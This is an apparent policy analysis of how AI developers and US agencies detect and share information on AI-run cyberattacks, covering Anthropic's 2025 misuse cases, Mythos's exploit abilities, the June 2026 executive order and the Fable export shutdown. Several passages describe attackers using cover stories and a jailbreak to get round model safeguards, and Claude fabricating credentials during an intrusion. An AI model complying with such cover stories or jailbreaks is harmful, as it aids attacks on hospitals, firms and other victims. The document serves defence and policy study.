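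Claude's training and the filters on individual requests did not stop the hackers at first. Anthropic says it eventually detected them because their activity was sustained. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It does not name the authorities or give the date it told anyone. In the extortion case, Anthropic says it shared technical indicators with "key partners".

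Anthropic found the extortion campaign in June but did not publish its account until 27 August. It published its account of the espionage campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. Most attackers would have changed addresses by then, so only a private warning could have helped a victim block them. Neither account explains whether the victims already knew about the intrusions, so readers cannot judge how much time Anthropic's detection gained them.

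### The argument over missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the November account gave defenders nothing to act on. He said it contained no indicators and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools already detect. In a BleepingComputer article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he suggested that Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid being challenged on them.

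Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to give them to the general public. That answers the complaint for a large technology company with an agreement, but not for a hospital without one, and outsiders still cannot check the story. They also cannot fully check the attribution to China. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and the group's habit of working from nine to six and taking weekends off, but he said he could not reveal all the evidence.

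Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but, unlike Beaumont, wanted to see prompts, code samples, and where the model failed or needed a person. Those details would help defenders for longer than a list of addresses, though the prompts could also help imitators. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, added a public entry for the campaign to its widely used catalogue of attack techniques, so security teams can at least compare the techniques with what their own tools detect.

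Beaumont was right that the techniques were mostly ordinary. Anthropic itself reported that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools. AI gave them speed and the ability to attack many targets at once. A detector that recognises one of those tools may work just as well when a model is running it, but no public evidence from the campaign establishes whether defenders can respond before the model has moved on.

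Other companies' reports from the same year are consistent with this. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from October 2025, that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024, including ones used for scams and propaganda as well as hacking. It found that attackers were mostly adding AI to familiar methods to work faster. Google's threat intelligence group reported in November that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had used malicious software in Ukraine that generated its commands with a language model while it ran. The same month, Microsoft described a backdoor, a hidden way back into a network, whose operators sent it commands through one of OpenAI's services but hardly used OpenAI's models.

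The volume of reporting has since grown. A public catalogue of malware research attaches 37 group labels to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, though a label can refer to a fraudster rather than a hacking group.

### How shared access could help detect an attack

An agency, a developer and a defender each have information that would help the others recognise an attack run by a model. They could combine it in five steps. Some of the steps have precedents, but no public account describes anyone carrying out the whole sequence.

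A tester can run the model on a practice network, a closed group of computers that resembles a company's network. The tester installs sensors, gives the model a goal such as copying the customer database, and lets it attack. Interface access is enough, but to avoid refusals the tester needs either a version with reduced safeguards or a cover story like the ones the hackers used. The American and British institutes ran models in closed environments in 2024, mainly to count how many exercises the models solved. CyberScoop reported that researchers at New York University used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

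Testers should record the traces an attack leaves on the network and in the model's exchanges. The network traces are timestamped connections, login attempts, commands and changed files, and the model traces are timestamped requests and replies. Matching the two by time shows which reply produced which event. The tester already has both sets, so this again takes only interface access. Hidden reasoning might explain why the model chose a command, but a defender will never see it during a real attack. The government experts who read o1's transcripts in 2024 had the model's half of such a record. None of the published test reports from that year describes anyone collecting the network half for defenders to use.

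Deriving behavioural signs of an AI-run attack requires traces or developers' logs, but not model weights. A useful sign has to distinguish the model from both a human intruder and ordinary scanning software, which is also fast. The espionage campaign suggests some candidates, such as several operations a second kept up for hours, combined with changes of approach after each failure, which simple scanners don't make. Because Claude made things up, a run of login attempts with passwords that never existed might be another sign, though this is a guess that would need testing. Developers have already done their own version of this work. After the extortion case, Anthropic started building a classifier (a program that sorts activity into categories) for that type of attack.

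Such signs are limited because many of them probably come from the attacker's control program more than from the model. An attacker could hide the attack's pace by adding a random delay between commands, though this would slow the attack. Testers would have to repeat the work with different control programs as well as different models, and even then they would be guessing what attackers will build.

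A bank can test its sensors by replaying the recorded attack traffic through them and counting what they catch, then running them on a normal day's traffic and counting the false alarms. This requires only the recordings, but to learn what the model does after a sensor blocks it, the bank needs access to the live model through an interface. A test using recordings of the September campaign would have settled much of the dispute between Beaumont and Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor its critics published one, and testing sensors this way against attacks run by models seems to be only a proposal.

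The victim of an attack usually sees the attacker's server and not the developer's, so an internet address alone may not reveal that a model was involved. Comparing times in the victim's records with those in the developer's logs may reveal it. If a command appears on the victim's network at 14:03:09 and the developer's logs show a model writing the same command at 14:03:07, the developer has probably found the attacker's account. It can then look for other victims in that account's history. None of this requires access to the model's weights.

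Companies have tried simpler forms of this last step with some success. Microsoft shared its findings about the backdoor with OpenAI, which identified and disabled an access key and the account behind it. Anthropic's August report describes another case, in which North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities. Anthropic found many of the accounts through public reporting and then more through private sharing partnerships.

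So an agency can do nearly all the useful detection work on a commercial model without a copy of its weights. A copy would also allow secret exercises, but these are a weak reason for a transfer whose stated purpose is to detect attacks. The main thing the agency lacks is the developer's logs, which raise separate problems.

### Two illustrative examples

The numbers in both examples are invented.

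Suppose an attacker sends 100 suspicious requests to each of four developers, and each developer investigates an account only when it reaches 150. None of them would investigate. If they pooled their counts, they would see 400 requests, well above the threshold.

Most existing channels would not help here, because they carry finished findings and none of the four developers has one to share. The developers would have to pool records of activity that none of them considers worth investigating. They would also have to work out that four accounts with different names and email addresses belong to one person, perhaps from a payment card or the machine he connects from. And they would have to raise the threshold from 150, because a legitimate security tester who sent 50 requests to each company would total 200 and come under investigation. A pooled threshold of 300 would avoid flagging her and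 still catch the attacker.

Each developer could instead lower its own threshold to 100 and catch him without sharing anything. But each would then investigate more innocent customers, and an attacker who guessed the new limit could stop at 90.

The other example shows how rare attackers make even a good detector unreliable. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the innocent ones:

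- Correct alerts: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- False alarms: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alerts that are correct: 99 ÷ 10,099 ≈ 1 percent

The developer gets about 10,100 alerts, of which 99 are correct. At half an hour per alert, its investigators would need around 5,000 hours.

Threat intelligence could considerably reduce the number of accounts to examine. Suppose an agency's list of suspicious addresses matches 90 percent of the malicious accounts and 0.1 percent of the innocent ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Of the flagged accounts, about 89 malicious and 10 innocent ones would match the list. Investigators would then have about 99 accounts to examine, and about nine in ten would be malicious.

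Real lists are unlikely to be that complete, given how little the two vendors' lists in *A different cup of TI?* overlapped. If the agency's list covered 3 percent of the attackers, roughly the overlap between those vendors, the match would produce about 13 accounts, 3 of them malicious. The other 96 attackers that the detector had flagged would still be among some 10,000 unexamined alerts. The list would still be useful, since the developer could check those 13 accounts first. But the value of the exchange depends almost entirely on how much the agency knows that the developer doesn't, and agencies have published very little that would help estimate that.

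### Privacy, and models that nobody watches

People put medical questions, legal problems and their employers' unpublished source code into requests to AI models. In the example of the 10 million accounts, a developer that forwarded every alert to an agency would hand over records on about 100 innocent customers for each attacker. The 2015 sharing law's rule on personal information would give these customers little protection, because the developer would not yet know which of them were innocent. Pooling records from four developers would also include people whom no detector had flagged.

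In a less intrusive arrangement, the developer keeps its logs. The agency sends it a list of internet addresses, and the developer searches its records and returns only the matches. But the developer then learns whom the agency is tracking, which may be secret. Scrambling the addresses with a one-way mathematical function offers little protection, because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older type, and a computer can scramble them all and see which ones match. A technique called private set intersection offers better protection, because it lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. However, it works on exact matches, so it would not detect a suspicious pattern of behaviour.

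No arrangement between agencies and commercial developers covers an attacker who runs a model on his own machines. The malicious software in Google's Ukrainian case used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. It reached the model through Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models and so may have had useful logs. If the hackers had run their own copy, nobody outside the group would have had logs.

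Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found the Chinese group's choice of Claude odd, because a state that wanted to stay hidden could use a private model. She suspected that the hackers wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work than the models they could run in private. If so, developers will keep catching attackers who want the best model and can't get it any other way, but they will see fewer attacks as freely available models improve. When attackers use those models, defenders have to rely on traces in the victim's network. The practice-network steps work as well for those models as for commercial ones.

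### New channels for AI threats

CISA published its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, before either of Anthropic's accounts appeared. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is the agency's programme for working with companies. The playbook lists what a company should report about an AI incident or vulnerability and explains how CISA will handle and share the information. CISA developed it through two exercises in 2024 with AI companies and other agencies. The playbook is voluntary and deals mainly with attacks on AI systems. It applies less well when a customer uses a working AI system to attack someone else, as in both of Anthropic's cases.

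In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. The members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies that would have to pool their counts to catch the attacker in the first example. The agreement covers flaws in their models and safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. But only developers are party to it, so a bank or a water company learns nothing from it unless a member passes the information on. The Forum has not published figures on how much its members exchange.

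The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for a body with a wider reach, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security would set up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry. Developers would use it to compare threats and brief the government, and agencies could then alert companies in every sector.

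In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing information-sharing centre, argued that no new centre was needed. It pointed out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that no one has set up an ISAC for phishing. Hospitals and banks already belong to centres that understand their systems, discuss AI threats and exchange information with other centres. IT-ISAC also argued that nothing now prevents the government from sharing any intelligence it has about AI-enabled attacks.

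IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its argument is persuasive for distributing warnings. A hospital doesn't need a separate feed to tell it that the person attacking its network used a model. The case for a new centre is stronger for collecting evidence. Developers have evidence, such as prompts and the pattern of a model's requests, that the older centres were not designed to handle, and they have reasons to compare it with each other before anyone turns it into a warning. A small group of developers that sent its results through the existing centres would meet both needs, and the Forum's agreement already provides about half of that.

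By February 2026 the government's plan for an AI information-sharing centre had reached the stage of a draft memo. Nick Andersen, then the head of cybersecurity at CISA, said there was no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating private groups and to get the centre right so that industry would not feel the need to build a parallel one later. The centre does not appear to have opened since.

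A new centre would still have to persuade its members to contribute. At a conference in 2026, Denise Anderson, who runs the health sector's ISAC, recalled that banks had at first been reluctant to put their names to what they shared. Their centre made sharing easier, and members contributed more once they saw who else was contributing. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) also reported that leaders of three ISACs at the event feared AI-written analysis could fill their feeds with poor material and lose them their members' trust. Members of CISA's automated system had similarly complained about poor indicators years earlier.

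### The law lapses twice

The 2015 sharing law was set to expire after ten years, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) give the dates.

| Date | Event |
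|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extends it to 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expires again |
| 3 February 2026 | The president signs an extension to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moves the expiry to 11 December 2026 |

The first gap began just after Anthropic's ten-day investigation and ended the day before the company published its account. Any company that shared indicators from the case in October did not know whether the law would protect it. The February extension was retroactive to 30 September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This helped companies that had already shared information, but it came too late to encourage others to share during the first gap.

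The lapses seem to have reduced sharing less than one might expect. CISA kept its automated system running, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) had reported it would, and Computer Weekly judged that the first lapse had a limited effect on actual sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, also saw little change, but he thought the uncertainty had discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Because his own members are committed sharers, he has a less direct view of firms that never started. AI developers are relatively new to these exchanges, so the discouraged firms are the more relevant group here.

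A long renewal of the information-sharing law has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, is holding it up because he wants it to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes two bills in the Senate and one in the House that would extend the law to 2035, none of which has reached a final vote. In November 2026 banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to put a renewal to 2035 into the annual defence bill, as DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

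Daniel would prefer a shorter renewal of the current text, to give Congress time to rewrite it for AI. He told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but that the law should mention threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train a competing model. These attacks are hard to describe as security intrusions, since the attacker may only be asking questions through an ordinary account. A developer that wanted to warn its rivals about such an attacker might therefore be unsure whether the immunity applied.

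### A council without its legal shield

Besides exchanging indicators, companies and agencies held discussions in person through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), created in 2006. Its meetings were exempt from rules requiring public access, and companies also relied on it for protection against antitrust and other legal trouble. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished the council in March 2025.

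This loss reduced sharing. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until the department restored legal protection. Representatives of several industries said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government, Smart Cities Dive reported.

Companies reacted more strongly to the loss of the council than to the lapses in the statute, perhaps because the council was gone for 15 months. The statute lapsed twice, for six weeks and for four days, and most people expected Congress to renew it. The legal risks also differ. Software can send a list of addresses with little risk, but executives of competing firms who discuss an incident may get into their suppliers, costs and future plans, and the 2015 law's antitrust provision does not clearly cover all of that. Legal protection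 probably matters most for the frank conversations that supply the context many indicators lack.

The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived on 1 July 2026 with a notice that Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026) summarises. It can still hold sensitive discussions in private, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the department's filing leaves out the liability protection. Cybersecurity Dive had identified liability as one of the biggest unresolved issues while the plan was awaiting approval.

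The government also has more control over who takes part. Private councils used to choose their own representatives, but CISA now approves them and may appoint others, according to The HIPAA Journal. BSA, a software industry group, praised the new structure. In WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*, Jennifer Lyn Walker of the water industry's centre hoped that it would revive the old collaboration but was concerned about the lack of liability protection. An AI developer that joined would face the same uncertainty as an oil company, and would have the further difficulty that its most useful evidence is about its own customers.

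The administration was still looking for a solution in November 2026. Its AI task force, a group of advisers, discussed national standards for how developers share cybersecurity information and ways to get critical industries to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA, which runs both ANCHOR-CI and the automated indicator system, had no visible part in the group. In Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), experts said that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with the companies that operate critical infrastructure.

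## January to June 2026: Mythos, the executive order and the first restrictions on release

The hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 used a model that anyone could buy. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to sell to the general public because the model was so good at breaking into software. Over the next three months the US government told its agencies to design a voluntary scheme for getting early access to such models, barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and asked OpenAI to hold back its next release.

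### What Mythos could do

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a flaw in it and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed, such as taking over the machine. Anthropic's earlier models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new model could do both.

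Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and asked the model, in roughly one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first scored each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then read the code, starting with the most promising files, ran the program to check their guesses, and wrote up any flaw with a demonstration attack. A final copy filtered out flaws that were real but trivial. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

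UK AISI ran its own tests and describes them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The table compares the new model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next best at the time.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: working exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, over several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Anthropic: fully patched open-source targets in which the model seized control of the program | 0 | 10 |
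| UK AISI: average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | 16 | 22 |
| UK AISI: complete takeovers of that network in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

No earlier model had finished the whole simulated attack, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. On separate expert-level hacking exercises, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

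The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. It had no defenders or common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it had a way in. The test could not show whether a defender would have noticed the attack, which is what a bank or hospital most needs to know. On a second network, built around industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never finished the attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records a later UK AISI result in which the model finished that one too, in 3 of 10 attempts.

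Epoch AI, a research group, also checked Anthropic's claims against about fifteen public and private benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure skill at exploiting flaws, and Epoch AI was much less sure that the model had improved as much at finding them. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use to people looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

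Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws is hard to check. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of them when the company published the claim, so it could describe only a few. For some of the others, it published digital fingerprints of its notes, which will let it prove later that it had the notes at the time. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases, and the company extrapolated from that sample to the rest.

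The difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it matters for the decision to restrict the model, because a defender mostly needs to know about the flaw, while an attacker also needs an exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack. The independent evidence is also strongest for that ability.

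### Who received it

Anthropic expects models like this to help defenders more than attackers eventually, but thought attackers might gain more at first. The model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than from training it specifically to hack, so other developers' models were likely to acquire the skill too. Anthropic therefore gave selected organisations a head start on repairs. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme. The 12 launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They used the model through Anthropic's interface or a cloud company's. Anthropic said it would not offer models of this class widely until it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

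Government access was more uneven. In February, the Department of Defense had moved to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Yet Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA, which is part of the department, was using Mythos Preview, though they did not establish what for. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through UK AISI.

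CAISI was reportedly also testing the model. CISA, which warns hospitals and water companies about cyber threats, had received a briefing but could not use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, though Axios could not tell whether that was why it lacked access. In June, Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported talks about having CISA coordinate scans of federal networks with Mythos. An unnamed source told CPO Magazine that one CISA team was already scanning government software with it. If these reports are right, an intelligence agency had the model well before CISA did.

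### CAISI's agreements of 5 May

Meanwhile, CAISI was widening its formal access to unreleased models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail than earlier announcements on how CAISI carried out its 40-odd evaluations. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. People well beyond CAISI's own staff may therefore use the reduced-safeguard versions.

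The agreements also support testing in classified settings. An agency could run classified exercises on a model that stays on the developer's computers, or move a copy of the model onto a government network. NIST's announcement is consistent with either. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so agencies are more likely to use a copy for the most sensitive tests, but no public document confirms that any developer has supplied one.

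CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which MeriTalk identifies as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. The new terms reflect instructions from the Secretary of Commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies gained or lost protection against leaks, or whether anyone agreed to pay for damage.

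The same announcement called CAISI the industry's main US government contact for testing commercial models. Four weeks later, the president gave the NSA the most important decision about those models.

### How the May draft became the June order

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

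He signed a revised version on 2 June. Executive Order 14409 (the June 2026 order), which appears on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* page, is mostly about protecting the government's own computers, but it also creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Section 3, on frontier models, gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework for access, in consultation with other offices.

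Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA then determines which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn why its model qualified. There is good reason to keep the test secret, because companies could train their models to do well or badly on a public one. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

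Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, which receive the model early to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen critical infrastructure. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the same provision in the draft, warned that joint selection lets officials favor some companies over others, because a company left off the list may be less prepared for new attacks. They thought the security benefit outweighed that drawback.

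The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the framework to specify them. It also does not define "access". A developer could satisfy the wording by providing an ordinary interface account, a version of the model with reduced safeguards or a copy of the weights, and the risk of a leak differs greatly between them.

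### When the 30 days begin

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to other trusted partners, as the Congressional Research Service also makes clear. That release may come weeks or months before the public one. Press accounts, however, often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that the government could vet models for up to a month before the public gets them.

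Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. The government could have it from 2 August, 30 days before those partners and 60 days before the public. The order does not require the government's access to end when the partners' access begins, so officials might keep testing throughout September. The common misreading counts the 30 days back from the public release, so officials would first see the model on 1 September, the same day as the banks. If a developer has no trusted partners and releases straight to the public, it is unclear which date the 30 days are counted from, though the sensible reading is that they would run before the public release.

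According to PPC Land (2026), the leaked May draft used the same wording but with 90 days, so access in the example could have begun on 3 June. Some in the industry had sought 14 days, which would have moved it to 18 August. Fortune reported that the final figure was still shorter than others in the industry had expected.

The length of the review period affects how many models the government must handle at once. Neil Chilson, an AI policy researcher whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if every model qualified and the government used its full time, reviewers would be handling about six models at once under the 90-day draft and two under the 30-day order. The shorter period may therefore allow more attention to each model, unless the agencies hire enough people to review six. The order provides no new money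 for hiring.

PPC Land also reported a concern that the 90-day period could stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own testing. The final text shortens the period but does not remove the problem. UK AISI had tested several American models before release, and if it counts as one of the "other trusted partners", a developer that follows the order's sequence would give the US government access to a model before giving it to UK AISI.

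### What the order leaves out

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This prevents officials from relying on section 3 to demand a licence, but it does not ban licensing altogether, because section 5(a) preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

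Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its staff. Such clauses are standard in executive orders, but this one matters because the government is asking companies to trust it with valuable property. If an agency ignored the confidentiality requirements and a model leaked, the developer could not sue for breach of the order and would need a contract with the agency or another law to recover its losses. The owner of a server damaged in a test would be in the same position, but probably without a contract to rely on.

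### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went only to selected Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in News Times (2026), he required Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was.

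The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and its wording also covered the British institute that had helped test Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

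The administration's stated reason was that hostile users might jailbreak the models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the departments that normally review export licences had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

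Anthropic answered that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could write it, including its own small Haiku 4.5. The company also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing by the US government, UK AISI and others. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product, no developer could release a new model.

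That comparison is specific, and other researchers with Amazon's report could repeat it, but it comes from the company that was losing sales. The government can fairly reply that one jailbreak within three days of the public release suggested attackers might soon find worse ones. But it does not appear to have published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had evidence of that risk or was reacting only to Amazon's report.

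Anthropic and the government settled on a technical fix, a new classifier trained by Anthropic. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI believed that about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the shutdown was necessary.

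On 26 June, Lutnick issued a letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence (quoted in Reddie, 2026). Bove reported that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and customers could use it again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

### Whether using a model is an export

Under US export rules, a "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of Fable is probably not a release, because the customer receives answers without seeing the weights or the code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a copy. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the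 rules do not treat finished software as a release of its source code merely because a skilled engineer could reconstruct the code from it.

Handing over the weights would probably be a release under export law. A developer that gave a foreign government a copy of a model for testing would therefore face more legal risk than one that offered an account, in addition to the greater security risk.

Another weakness in the letter's legal basis was that it cited a rule aimed at military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often sent private letters of this kind to chip companies about particular customers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Members of Congress questioned the new use of the power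 in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

### What Anthropic offered afterwards

When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide computing power for the testers' research and staff to work alongside them. Much of this built on testing Anthropic already did.

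Under the new commitments, Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and give them its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. Early delivery could be useful, since the public account of the 2025 espionage case came two months after Anthropic detected the hackers. However, the commitment has no deadline, and warning victims through finished reports is slow.

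The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. With a shared scale, both sides would have had to say which of these measures they disagreed about, though it would not have bound the Commerce Department.

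### OpenAI's preview, and the question of pressure

While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI received a request from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The voluntary framework was not due until August, so there was no agreed test yet for deciding which models to restrict in this way.

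OpenAI complied on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced three models. The most capable, Sol, roughly matched Mythos Preview on one exploit benchmark while producing about a third as much text. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and built parts of exploits, but did not produce a complete working attack. Terra, a cheaper model, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so withholding Terra probably protected the public less than withholding Sol did. Around 20 organisations took part in the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent because it kept useful tools from defenders, among others. The government cleared a wider release in July.

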